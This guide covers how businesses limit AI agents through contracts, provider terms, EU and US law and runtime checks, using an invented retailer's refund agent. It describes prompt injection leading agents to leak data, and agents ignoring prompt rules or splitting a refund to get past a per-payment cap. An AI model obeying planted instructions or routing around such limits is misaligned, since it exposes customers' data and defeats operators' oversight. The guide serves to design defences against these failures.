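# Limits that operators set on AI agents by contract and at run time, and the law that governs them

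## Who sets limits on an AI agent, and how the law bears on them

An AI agent is software built on a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as issuing a refund or sending an email, with little step-by-step human direction. Businesses use agents to answer customers, process invoices and write code. Because nobody approves each step, a business that uses an agent usually restricts it. It can write restrictions into agreements, and it can run software that checks what the agent is about to do and blocks it if necessary. Statutes require some restrictions and prohibit others, and many lawful restrictions have no effect on the customer dealing with the agent.

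As an example, an invented online retailer of household goods is based in the United States and has customers there and in the European Union. Its customer-service agent handles 40,000 conversations a month, reads orders, sends email and may refund up to $150 on its own. The retailer built the agent itself on a language model that it rents from another company, and customers know the agent by the retailer's name.

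### What the agent does

Suppose a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken and asks for her money back. The retailer's software sends the model a text containing the retailer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the customer's message and a description of the available tools. The model takes its goal from this text and produces a plan, perhaps only a line long, to find the order, check the delivery date and refund the customer. It then produces a tool call, a short structured request to look up the order. The model cannot open the order database itself, so ordinary software around it carries out the request and adds the result, say an $85 lamp delivered on Tuesday, to the text. The model then runs again on the longer text and requests an $85 refund. The cycle repeats until the model produces a closing reply.

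Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, call such a sequence an execution path. They have seen paths range from a handful of steps to thousands, and the same agent may take a different path each time it does the same task, because the model picks each step as it goes. The result of an early step also becomes input to later ones. In one of their scenarios, an agent reads a support ticket that contains hidden instructions, follows them, and gives away account data, an attack usually called prompt injection. Neither reading a ticket nor answering a question breaks a rule, so a reviewer who looked at either step alone would miss the harm, which lies in the order of events.

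### Who stands around it

The model provider makes the underlying model and supplies it under terms that include a usage policy, which lists the uses the provider forbids. The retailer is the operator, because it uses the agent in its business and sets the agent's instructions and permissions. The customer who asks about the lamp is a user, as is an employee who deals with an agent directly. Anyone else the agent affects is a third party, such as a courier firm whose website the agent visits to track a parcel, or a stranger who receives someone else's order details because of a mistyped address.

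The model provider, the operator and the user can all give the agent instructions. Model providers generally train their models to put the provider's rules first, then the operator's, then the user's. Third parties have no authority to instruct the agent, although text they wrote may still reach the model, as the support ticket did. Some operators buy a finished agent from a vendor, which adds another company between them and the model provider.

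According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), when an agent is built on another company's model, EU regulators supervise both the model and the system around it, and different companies may be responsible for each. The retailer therefore cannot assume that its model provider's compliance work covers the agent.

### Contractual limits and runtime checks

The retailer could set its $150 cap in an agreement, in the system prompt or in code, and the cap's effect depends greatly on which it uses.

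A contractual limit is a restriction on the agent's use or behaviour written into an agreement. If the retailer had bought its agent from a vendor, the agreement could have forbidden refunds above $150 without approval and made the vendor pay for any excess. According to *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a guide from the law firm Mayer Brown, the parties can set out an authorised action profile that records the agent's business purpose, the systems and data it may reach, what it may do without approval, what needs a person's approval and what it may never do. Such a clause cannot stop the payment system from sending $400 on a Sunday night. It is enforced afterwards, when one party claims breach and the other has to pay or put things right.

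A sentence in the system prompt takes almost no effort to write, so many operators add no other limit. Kaptein and colleagues grant that a prompt makes a violation less likely, but nothing blocks the forbidden request if the model produces it anyway. Violations also add up with volume. If 1,000 of the retailer's 40,000 monthly conversations involved a claim above $150 and the model disregarded the instruction in 1% of those, the retailer would pay ten excessive refunds a month and might learn of them only from the accounts.

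A runtime check is software that examines an agent's inputs, outputs or proposed actions as it works and can block, change or pause them. For the refund cap, a few lines of code between the model and the payment system block any refund above $150. They block a $400 refund whether the model proposed it because of a clever customer, a prompt injection or an error.

Checks also have gaps. Kaptein and colleagues point out that ordinary access control, which gives an agent some tools and withholds others, ignores what the agent did earlier. An agent allowed to both read a database and send email could therefore leak the database. They propose judging each proposed action against the agent's whole sequence of actions so far. The proposal deserves some caution, since the paper reports no implementation or experiments and two of its three authors work for a vendor. But the weakness it describes exists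 in any agent that holds both permissions, including the retailer's.

An operator needs both contractual and run-time limits because each covers matters the other does not. Code that blocks a $400 refund does not determine who bears the loss if the code fails, who must keep the logs, or whether the operator may inspect a vendor's system. A contract can settle these questions and can also require a vendor to build the check. Mayer Brown suggests that operators contract for transaction caps, rate limits, read-only defaults and a way to roll actions back. However, a contract cannot bind people who never signed it.

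### Required, forbidden and internal limits

Whether written in a contract or in code, a limit can stand in three different relations to the law.

A required limit is a restriction that the law obliges the operator to impose. Suppose the retailer branches into clothing and offers, under its own name, an image tool that shows shoppers in an outfit. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act, the EU's general statute on artificial intelligence, has banned the supply of systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban extends to tools built for an innocent purpose if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the supplier lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added the ban. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, give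 examples of safeguards, including training the model to refuse, runtime guardrails on prompts, content filters and usage restrictions. In *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), the law firm William Fry infers that a supplier with only contract terms would struggle to show that its safeguards are adequate. That seems right, since usage restrictions are only one item on a mostly technical list.

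A forbidden limit is a restriction that the law does not let the operator impose, such as a line in the system prompt telling the agent never to reveal that it is software. Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires providers to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know, from the start of the first interaction, that they are dealing with AI. The only general exception is for cases where this is obvious. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a set of official answers, lists AI agents among the systems covered and calls for reading the exception narrowly. Fines for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

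The $150 cap is an internal limit, which is lawful but does not bind outsiders who were not told of it. If the agent writes to a customer, "We will refund your $400 table," the check blocks the payment, but the customer still has the promise in writing and knew nothing of any cap. She can argue apparent authority, the rule that a business is bound when its own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe its representative may act for it. That argument would be much harder to make if the retailer had stated next to the chat window that refunds above $150 need a person's approval. The legal effect of a limit therefore depends as much on what the retailer showed its customers as on how the limit is worded.

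### The bodies of law that recur

Contract and agency law come up most often. Agency law governs people who act on behalf of others, and its "agent" is a legal person, which an AI agent almost certainly is not. According to an analysis on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' articles, American courts are likely to ask instead whether the company that deployed the software authorised the conduct. Actual authority could come from explicit instructions, settings and permission toggles, or be implied if the company repeatedly let the agent do a kind of task without stepping in. A company that knowingly keeps the benefit of an unauthorised act may also ratify it, which makes it count as authorised after the fact. The analysis describes these questions as unsettled in the United States, but cites a Canadian tribunal that held an airline liable for what its chatbot told a passenger about bereavement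 fares, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity.

Consumer protection law governs what the agent tells customers and what terms the retailer can hold them to. Data protection law applies because every order record describes a person. Discrimination law matters when an agent helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a discount, and it can reach beyond the operator. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let applicants pursue discrimination claims, without deciding whether they were valid, against a company that supplies screening software to employers, on the theory that the supplier acted as the employers' agent. Computer-access law, which penalises entering other people's systems without permission, matters as soon as the agent leaves the retailer's own systems, for instance to log in to the courier's site.

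Some statutes are written specifically for AI. California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from defending a lawsuit on the ground that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This covers both the model provider and the retailer. The EU's AI Act is much broader, but its amended text, which the law firm Osborne Clarke published in marked-up form as *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves the EU's data protection and consumer protection rules in force. An agent that complies with the AI Act can therefore still break the law by misleading a customer.

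### Roles and dates in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* states that the Act's definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose AI model are broad enough to cover them. A company's duties depend on its role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority in the course of business.

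An operator can be a provider as well as a deployer, even if another company made the model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say so, and count as a provider a company that develops a chatbot in-house and puts it into service in the EU for its own use and under its own name. On that reading the retailer is both, and must itself disclose that customers are talking to AI. If it had bought a finished agent and run it unchanged under the vendor's brand, the vendor would be the provider and the retailer only a deployer. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Being based in the United States does not exempt the retailer, because the Act applies to providers wherever they are if they put a system into service in the EU.

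The Act uses "operator" to cover providers, deployers, importers, distributors and others, so a sentence in it about operators may concern companies that run no agent.

The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The Act singles out these systems because they can seriously affect health, safety or fundamental rights. The main dates are now as follows.

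| Date | What applies from then | Effect on the retailer's agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as harmful manipulation | Applies to what the agent says to customers |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose AI models | Falls on the model provider |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties under Article 50 | The agent must disclose that it is AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; end of the grace period for marking AI-generated content | Matters for an image tool; marking may also apply to the agent's emails |
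| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit assessment | None, unless the retailer gives the agent such a task |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as lifts, toys and medical devices | None |

The marking duty in the fourth row requires providers to make AI-generated text, images, audio and video detectable by machine as artificial. Providers had four extra months to comply for systems on the market before 2 August 2026.

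An ordinary customer-service agent is not high-risk under this scheme, but it would become so if the retailer used it to assess whether customers were creditworthy enough to pay by instalments. A high-risk system in service before the relevant date comes under the new duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. The article does not define a significant change, so an operator that regularly replaces the underlying model could face a dispute over whether it has made one.

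The new dates are fixed. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), legislators did not tie them to the publication of technical standards, so companies should not plan on another extension. On 3 December 2026, William Fry still gave the same two dates for the high-risk duties. Much of the guidance from before July 2026, including the paper by Kaptein and colleagues, gives August 2026 as the start of those duties, which is no longer correct.

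## Reading and writing the contracts that restrict an agent

The retailer has one agreement with its model provider and another with its customers. If it buys the agent instead of building it, it has a third with the vendor. Restrictions pass down this chain because each company has to hold the next one to the rules it has accepted itself. Responsibility for the agent's actions mostly passes down too, but it tends to stop at the operator because the law often prevents the operator from passing it on to customers.

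### The model provider's terms

A provider's terms usually include a usage policy, a main agreement that covers payment, ownership and liability, and supplementary terms for particular products. An operator should read the supplementary terms first, because at both OpenAI and Anthropic they prevail where they conflict with the main agreement. They may also be newer. OpenAI updated its supplement on 13 November 2026. In October, its main agreement was still dated 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a page on a site that tracks companies' terms and summarises them by machine.

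OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make customers who use OpenAI's own agent features responsible for purchases, and for the actions agents take and the content agents share on their behalf. Customers must also provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting appropriate limits and reviewing what the agent does. A customer that sets no limits may therefore be in breach even if nothing has gone wrong.

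If the retailer builds its own agent on OpenAI's model, the main agreement applies. Under the version approved for US government buyers in April 2026, the customer is responsible for all activity under its account, including activity by people who reach the model through the customer's own application (OpenAI, 2026). If a shopper tricks the retailer's agent into producing something the usage policy forbids, OpenAI can treat this as the retailer's violation.

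Anthropic's consumer terms of October 2025 have a similar rule: "You are responsible for all Inputs you submit to our Services and all Actions." The user also warrants that directing the model, Claude, to take actions will not violate any applicable law. That is a lot to promise in advance when the model chooses the steps. These terms do not cover the retailer, which would sign Anthropic's commercial terms. Those require the customer to follow the usage policy and to make reasonable efforts to see that its users do.

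Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent*, a law-firm note from November 2026, reports that one of the biggest builders of AI agents now makes business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The wording matches Meta's new Commercial Terms, due to take effect on 30 October 2026. Under those terms, as quoted in National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms*, customers "are solely responsible for and assume any and all risks" of the AI features. Meta's separate terms for business agents also require the customer to indemnify Meta (cover its losses and legal fees) when someone brings a claim over the customer's agent. If a shop's agent on WhatsApp misstates the refund policy, the shop may have to answer the shopper's claim and pay for Meta's defence as well.

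OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 already made the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs", so the wording is older than Dickinson Wright suggests when it presents this as a change in the bargain. Meta's version stands out more for its reach, since it binds any company that keeps using a Facebook page or a WhatsApp Business account for commercial purposes, and the only opt-out concerns arbitration.

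The customer gets rather little in return. OpenAI indemnifies customers of its API against claims that the model's output infringes intellectual property, but not if the customer disabled or ignored the relevant safety features or combined the output with other companies' products. An agent routinely combines the model's output with other software, so the retailer should not count on this indemnity.

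According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI's agreement also caps what a customer can recover at the fees it paid in the previous twelve months, and excludes lost profits. If the retailer pays $2,000 a month, the cap is $24,000. A mistaken $30 discount honoured for 1,000 customers would cost $30,000, and to recover anything the retailer would first have to show that OpenAI had breached the agreement. For beta features, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability to $1,000 or the past year's fees, whichever is lower, so a beta feature is a poor choice for anything that moves money.

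The same document lets Anthropic designate some models as "Covered Models" and, for these, retain and review the operator's data even if it had agreed to keep none. A retailer that has told shoppers that no outside company stores their messages could break that promise by switching to such a model.

Usage policies restrict which tasks operators give their agents more than how they word the instructions. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 forbids automating high-stakes decisions in areas like credit, employment and housing without human review. Anthropic's policy requires a qualified professional to review comparable decisions when they affect consumers. If the retailer wanted its agent to decide who may pay by instalments, it would need an approval gate, where the agent must stop until a person agrees, even if local law did not require one. Models sometimes break these policies, but that does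 not excuse the customer. Most customers have to accept the policies as written, although the Pentagon tried to have Anthropic's limits removed in early 2026.

A breach can stop the agent. According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI may limit or suspend access to meet a legal requirement, in response to a violation of the agreement or policies, or to prevent harm. Suspension would leave the retailer's 40,000 monthly conversations without an agent.

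### Which operator instructions the model is trained to follow

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are public documents that describe how each company wants its models to treat instructions. They matter for contracts because an operator that promises a customer or regulator a certain behaviour needs to know whether the model will follow the instruction to produce it.

The December 2025 version of the Model Spec sorts instructions into five levels of authority. Root rules are at the top, and nobody can override them. System rules, which only OpenAI can change, are second. Instructions from developers, OpenAI's word for operators who build on its models, are third. User instructions are fourth, and guidelines, which are defaults that a developer or a user can change, are last. If the retailer's prompt confines the agent to household goods and a shopper asks for help with her tax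 return, the agent should decline. The retailer can give the agent a name and a tone, and can widen or narrow what shoppers may ask of it, but cannot switch off a root rule, such as the one against sexual content involving minors.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, ranks Anthropic above operators and operators above users, but the ranking is not strict. Claude should treat an operator roughly as an employee treats a fairly trusted manager, following instructions without stated reasons as long as a legitimate business reason is plausible. The more harmful an instruction could be, the less benefit of the doubt the operator gets. Claude should readily follow a retailer's instruction not to discuss delivery times, for example, since the retailer may not want to make promises it cannot keep.

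Some protections for users apply whatever the operator writes. Claude should tell users what it cannot help with, so they can look elsewhere, and should refer them to emergency services when a life is at risk. It should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, or help an operator act illegally against users, for instance by collecting their data without authority or breaching consumer protection law. The retailer may call its agent Lumi and keep its system prompt confidential, but it may not have Lumi claim to be a woman in Ohio or tell shoppers they have no right of return when they do.

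Under both the Model Spec and the constitution, text that arrives through tools, such as a web page or an email the agent reads, has no authority to instruct the agent. This rule is meant to defend against prompt injection, but it depends entirely on training. Both documents describe what the providers aim for, and a model can fall short of either. An operator can use them to learn which instructions the model is meant to refuse. If breaking a permitted instruction would do serious harm, the operator still needs a runtime check.

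### Clauses for a contract with an agent vendor

Suppose the retailer replaces its home-made agent with one from a vendor. Loyal Agents, a project that compared AI companies' terms as of April 2026, points out that a vendor can accept duties in its customer agreement that the model provider refuses. An operator therefore has the best chance of getting a useful promise in its contract with the vendor.

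A buyer does not by default get a promise that an agent will act correctly. Mondaq's *Spotlight On Agentic AI* describes British contracts for agents that can issue refunds, many of which are ordinary software contracts with a few AI terms added. British law implies a duty of reasonable care and skill, which vendors often replace with a promise to follow good industry practice. Both standards concern how the vendor built the agent, so a vendor can meet them even if the agent pays the wrong customer. Vendors are usually unwilling to guarantee accuracy.

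A customer can instead ask the vendor for a promise about the software surrounding the model. No vendor can honestly guarantee that a language model will never propose a $400 refund, but it can guarantee that its code will not issue one. The sample clauses below follow this principle and are a starting point for a lawyer, not a finished contract.

| Clause | Sample wording for the retailer |
|---|---|
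| Schedule of permitted actions | "The Agent may read orders, email the customer named on an order, and issue refunds within Schedule 1. Any action not listed is prohibited." |
| Approval threshold | "If a refund would take the total refunded on an order above $150, the Agent shall wait for approval from an employee named in Schedule 2. The Vendor shall enforce this rule in software outside the model." |
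| Change notice | "The Vendor shall give 30 days' written notice before it changes the model, the system prompt or the tools, and shall let the Retailer test the new version first." |
| Audit | "The Vendor shall record every tool call, blocked action and approval, and shall supply the records within five working days of a request." |
| Suspension | "The Retailer may suspend the Agent at any time. The Vendor shall stop all actions within 15 minutes and pass open conversations to the Retailer's staff." |
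| Indemnity | "The Vendor shall reimburse the Retailer for losses and third-party claims arising from any action outside Schedule 1, whether or not the Vendor was at fault, up to $500,000. The general cap on liability does not apply." |

The schedule matters most, since the indemnity depends on it. Mayer Brown advises companies to define prohibited actions specifically and to confirm that an action beyond the agent's authority counts as a breach. Otherwise, a vendor can argue that the agent worked as designed and that the customer accepted the risk of errors. The last sentence of the indemnity addresses a common problem, in which a generous promise is subject to a cap of a few months' fees elsewhere in the contract.

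The threshold counts the total refunded on an order because an agent could otherwise avoid it by paying $400 in three instalments. A contract can also set different levels of supervision for different tasks. Mayer Brown lists three: the agent acts freely with later spot checks, acts under a supervisor who can override it, or waits for approval. The retailer might let the agent look up parcels freely, with later spot checks, and require approval for large refunds.

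The vendor is most likely to resist the clause on notice of changes, because it depends on its own supplier. ConductAtlas quotes a term that gives an OpenAI customer five business days after notice of a material reduction in service to decide whether to terminate. A vendor that receives such a notice cannot give the retailer 30 days' warning of the reduction. The retailer can instead ask the vendor to pass on any such notice within one working day of receiving it, and ask for a right to end the contract without penalty.

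### Terms with users

The last agreement in the chain is with the shopper. Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026) recommends that businesses offering AI to customers use clear scope provisions, realistic warranties, human-review requirements and careful limits on liability. The most useful wording for the retailer is "Our assistant can approve refunds of up to $150. Our staff decide on anything larger." It belongs beside the chat window, where it also weakens any claim that the assistant had apparent authority to approve more.

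Some companies go further and make the customer answer for an agent's mistakes. Target changed its terms in March ahead of a shopping assistant built on Google's Gemini. Under the new terms, the agent's purchases will be "considered transactions authorized by you", and the shopper must review what the agent does (Wilkins, *Target Warns That If Its AI Shopping Agent Makes an Expensive Mistake*). A spokesperson said the usual returns policy applies (Thubron, *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors*). For an ordinary mistaken purchase, that policy probably matters more than the clause.

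Banks have done the same for agents that customers bring from outside. Since 24 November 2026 Wells Fargo has treated an agent's instructions as if the customer had given them, even when the agent exceeds its mandate. Customers who withdraw an agent's authority must keep proof of the withdrawal. Realtid's *Bankerna*, a Swedish report on these terms, adds that such disclaimers apply only as far as the law allows.

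### Where the law overrides the contract

In the EU and the United Kingdom, an unfair term does not bind a consumer, even one who clicked to accept it. Balogun Harold's *Agentic Commerce* (2026) sets out the UK test, in section 62 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which is whether a term creates a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. The EU's 1993 directive on unfair terms has much the same test, and under both laws the term must also be contrary to good faith. Each law lists terms that may be unfair, including those that limit a business's obligation to honour commitments made by its agents. The drafters had human and corporate representatives in mind, and it is unsettled whether courts will extend this item to software. Even so, a retailer should not rely on a term such as "nothing our assistant writes is binding on us" when designing its refund process.

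The United States has no general statute of this kind. Courts there can refuse to enforce an unconscionable term, but unconscionability is usually harder for a customer to prove. Businesses get less protection than consumers almost everywhere. National Law Review advises Meta's business customers to plan as though the indemnity will be enforced, which is sensible advice for operators dealing with any large provider.

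Liability for physical injury is even harder to shift. Suppose a customer asks the retailer's agent how to clean a bath, and the agent recommends mixing bleach with an acid descaler. She does so, and the fumes put her in hospital.

If she lives in the EU, the new Product Liability Directive may help her. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and it makes manufacturers liable, without proof of fault, for injuries that a defective product causes. Manufacturers include companies that develop a product for their own use, which can include the retailer. The maker of a defective component, which could be the model provider, can be liable too. No contract term can limit or exclude this liability towards the injured person. The retailer could argue that the agent only gave her information, which the directive does not regard as a product, and a court would then have to decide whether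 the software itself was defective.

The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under a 1985 directive, which also bars such exclusions, but lawyers have long disputed whether it covers software. Neither directive covers a customer who has only lost money, so contract and consumer law still govern a wrongly refused refund.

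If she lives in California, AB 316 bars the retailer from arguing in its defence that the AI acted autonomously. The statute creates no new claim, so she must still prove her case, for example by showing that the retailer was negligent. The retailer also keeps its other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. It could point out that both bottles carried a warning against mixing.

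In both places, the "solely responsible" clause binds only the companies that agreed to it, so the customer can sue whichever of them the law makes liable. If she recovers from the model provider, the provider may seek reimbursement from the retailer. If the retailer pays her, it may recover nothing from the provider.

A contract cannot transfer criminal liability, and the United States may soon expand that liability. On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to Dickinson Wright, the bill would expose both the builders of agents and the businesses that run them to civil and criminal liability when the agents hack into other systems.

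### When a change of purpose makes the operator a provider

The EU's AI Act assigns roles regardless of what the parties call themselves in a contract. Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name or trademark on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk. In the first case, the parties may agree to allocate the duties differently.

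The change of purpose is the easiest to make by accident. If the retailer runs a vendor's customer-service agent, it could later have the agent assess which shoppers are creditworthy enough to pay by instalments by adding a paragraph to the system prompt and giving it access to payment histories, without altering any code. The article also covers general-purpose systems, so a personnel manager who sets up a general office assistant to rank job applicants could have the same effect. From 2 December 2027 the retailer would then have the duties of a high-risk provider, including risk management, technical documentation and an assessment of conformity before use. If it had built the agent itself, it would already have these duties as the provider.

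The original provider must cooperate with the new one and supply the information and technical access needed for compliance, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A vendor therefore has good reason to include a sentence such as "The Customer shall not use the Agent to evaluate creditworthiness or to select job applicants." A retailer that ignores this seemingly routine restriction breaches the contract and takes on a provider's full duties, with no right to the documents it needs to fulfil them.

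## Turning a written limit into a runtime check

The retailer's contract bars the agent from refunding more than $150 on an order unless an employee approves. Staff would shorten this to "no refund above $150 without a person", and a sensible employee could work from that. A programmer given the short version would have to ask whether exactly $150 needs approval, whether the limit covers one payment or the whole order, and whether store credit counts as a refund. The retailer must answer these questions whichever mechanism it uses to apply the limit.

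### One sentence, five mechanisms

The easiest option is to put the sentence in the system prompt. The model can then interpret it in context, and may realise that a customer who wants "$90 back on each of two chairs" is asking for $180. It may also ignore the sentence. *Evaluating LLM Agent Adherence to Hierarchical Safety Principles* (Potham, 2025) tested six models on one absolute rule, placed in the system prompt of a simple grid game, and average adherence ranged from 67% to 100% across models. Those models are now old, but *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure in a newer one. An agent built on GPT-4.1-mini was instructed not to leak confidential files, and in all five trials it emailed secret plans to an outsider after reading a document with planted instructions. A larger model would probably do better, but the retailer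 could not assume it would never fail.

A filter is a runtime check that classifies text as allowed or not, with some rate of error. The retailer could run one on incoming messages to find customers who press the agent to skip the approval. Because a filter usually examines only text, it cannot detect that a $90 refund is the second one on the same order. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers, distinguishes filters that finish before the agent starts from filters that run alongside it, which save time but risk wasted work. If the agent can issue refunds, a filter that runs alongside it could finish after the agent has issued the refund. Determined users can also evade filters, so a filter should not be the only safeguard on payments.

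Tool permissions control which tools the agent can call. If the retailer withholds the refund tool, the agent cannot issue a refund however a customer words the request. But tool permissions cannot set a dollar limit, so the retailer would have to send even $12 refunds to an employee. It could instead build a refund tool that accepts amounts only up to $150, though the agent could still refund more than that in total by calling the tool twice.

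A policy engine is a runtime check outside the model that applies fixed rules to a proposed action before it takes effect. Amazon Web Services' *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the example of a rule that lets only a user named John process refunds, and only below a set amount. The rule compares the user name and the amount in the tool call with fixed values, so persuasion has no effect on the result. The engine fails when the rule is wrong, when it lacks a fact that the rule needs, or when the agent can reach the payment system by another route.

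The last mechanism is the approval gate. In OpenAI's version, the model can still request the action, but the run pauses until someone approves or rejects it. The employee reviewing the request can notice things that no rule covers, such as a photograph of the wrong lamp. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a reviewer given a long text and little time may approve the request without checking it, and that a large number of agents can produce more requests than people can properly read. Whether a review satisfies the law is a separate question, particularly for decisions about people.

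The table lists the other practical differences, again assuming that 1,000 conversations a month involve a claim above $150 and that an employee needs four minutes to review each one.

| Mechanism | Information it uses | Who can change it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The whole conversation | Anyone who can edit the prompt | Almost none |
| Filter | The text it receives, often a single message | The team or vendor that sets its threshold | A delay, and customers stopped by mistake |
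| Tool permission | The agent's identity and the tool's name | Whoever administers the agent's accounts | Staff time for tasks the agent cannot do |
| Policy engine | The details of the tool call and any connected records | The owner of the rules | Engineers' time to write and update rules |
| Approval gate | Whatever the screen shows the employee | The manager who sets the threshold and names the approvers | About 67 staff hours a month |

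Operators tend to overlook the third column. An employee who rewrites the system prompt for a Christmas sale could delete the refund sentence without noticing. A rule in a separate engine would survive the edit, and AWS points out that an auditor can verify such rules independently of the application's code. This suggests that the retailer's finance department should own the refund rule, and that the people who write the agent's prompts should not be able to change it.

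### What counts as enforcement

Kaptein and colleagues describe a policy as a mathematical function:

π(A, P, s, Σ) → [0, 1]

A is the agent, including whatever the operator has recorded about its purpose and owner. P is the execution path so far, with the inputs and outputs of every step. The proposed action is s, such as a $150 refund on a particular order. Σ is the shared state, which holds facts from outside this agent's path, such as what other agents have done. The result is the probability that the action would break the policy. The same inputs must always give the same result so that an auditor can reconstruct why the software blocked one refund and allowed another.

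A system prompt is not a function of this kind, because it doesn't evaluate anything. A tool permission is a very simple case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. An approval counts as a step in the path, so a policy can block a large refund unless the path contains an approval.

When several policies apply, the probability that an action breaks at least one of them is 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…. If ten policies each give an action a 5% chance of being a violation, the combined score is about 40%, which may be enough to block an action that none of the ten would have blocked alone. Kaptein and colleagues concede that the scores in current systems express how serious a concern is, and that nobody has calibrated them against real violations. Most useful policies return only 0 or 1, and the refund limit should too. Breaking one such policy gives a combined score of 1, whatever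 the others return.

Even a good rule doesn't limit an agent that can avoid it. Kaptein and colleagues call compliance voluntary when the agent chooses whether to consult the policy engine, and enforced when no action can take effect without passing through the engine. Suppose the retailer gives its agent two tools, "check refund" and "issue refund". The model will usually call them in that order, but it may skip the first. If "issue refund" itself runs the check, and only the engine holds the password to the payment system, the model cannot skip the check.

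Palumbo and colleagues reach much the same condition, which they call complete mediation, and add that the facts supplied to the engine must be accurate. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) also reach it in *POLICYGUIDE*, where they prove that even an ideal check keeps an agent within its procedure only if it runs before every point at which the agent could first depart from it. A check on the refund tool meets this condition for payments but not for promises, which the agent can make without calling any tool.

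Ordinary business software can also easily break complete mediation. The retailer's agent might be able to move money by issuing store credit, sending a free replacement, changing the price of an order or cancelling it. Each of these needs the same rule. AWS notes that its engine covers tool traffic passing through its gateway, so the limit doesn't apply to a tool the retailer connects another way. An agent that can write and run its own code is even harder to contain, because the code may contact the payment system directly. Kaptein and colleagues advise limiting that ability or confining it to a controlled environment.

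The retailer also has to decide whether to block all refunds while the engine is down, which engineers call failing closed, or let them through unchecked. Kaptein and colleagues accept only failing closed where regulation demands a guarantee. It is the right choice for refunds too, since a customer can wait an hour for her money but the retailer may never recover an excessive payment.

### A $600 refund in four parts

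Suppose a retailer's rule is that no single refund may exceed $150, and a customer reports that a $600 dining table arrived with a split top. The agent proposes a $600 refund, the engine blocks it, and the agent then proposes $150 four times. Each payment satisfies the rule, and the customer gets her $600 though no employee has looked at the claim. The agent may not have meant to cheat. If it is told only that refunds above $150 are not possible, four smaller refunds are a reasonable way to help her.

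The fix is to add up the refunds on the order, as the contract clause does. Let x be the proposed amount, R the total already refunded on that order, and L the limit, which is $150 unless an employee has approved a higher total. The engine blocks the refund if R + x > L.

| Attempt | Amount | Total if paid | Rule per payment | Rule per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $150 | $150 | Allows | Allows |
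| 2 | $150 | $300 | Allows | Blocks |
| 3 | $150 | $450 | Allows | Blocks |
| 4 | $150 | $600 | Allows | Blocks |

Under the per-order rule, $150 leaves the account and an employee decides about the other $450. R stays at $150 after the first payment, so each later attempt would bring the total to $300. The higher totals in the table occur only under the per-payment rule.

If the engine calculates R from only the refunds in the current conversation, the customer can open a new chat for each $150 refund, and R will start at zero every time. The rule therefore needs the shared state Σ as well as the path P. The simplest source for R is the payment system's record of the order. R should not depend on the customer's statements or the model's output about earlier refunds.

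If two conversations run at the same time, the check in each can also return a total of zero and allow a $150 payment. Kaptein and colleagues raise this problem for shared state in general and suggest that the most sensitive rules may need strict consistency, which adds some delay. For refunds, the engine can reserve the amount on the order before it releases the payment, so that the check in the other conversation includes that $150.

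Even the per-order rule lets the agent pay the first $150 of a $600 claim without a person's approval, which the retailer may not want. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment on this gap, in which researchers asked an agent for an immediate $1,200 refund when the cap was $500 per call. The correct response was to pass the request to a person, but in nine of 60 runs the agent paid a partial refund within the cap. No run exceeded the cap. According to the paper, preventing the partial refunds would require a further rule, such as one requiring a manager's authorisation on record before any payment. The retailer could require approval whenever the claim exceeds $150, even if the first payment does not. But the size of the claim exists only in the conversation, so a model would have to extract it and might get it wrong.

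The same experiment shows why good behaviour in a trial can mislead. Two other set-ups, which divided the work among several agents, handled the request correctly in 57 and 54 of 60 runs, compared with 48 for the capped system. But neither had software that would have blocked the full $1,200 refund if a later version of the model had proposed it. For a limit on money, the retailer should prefer the capped system and then work on the 12 runs that went wrong.

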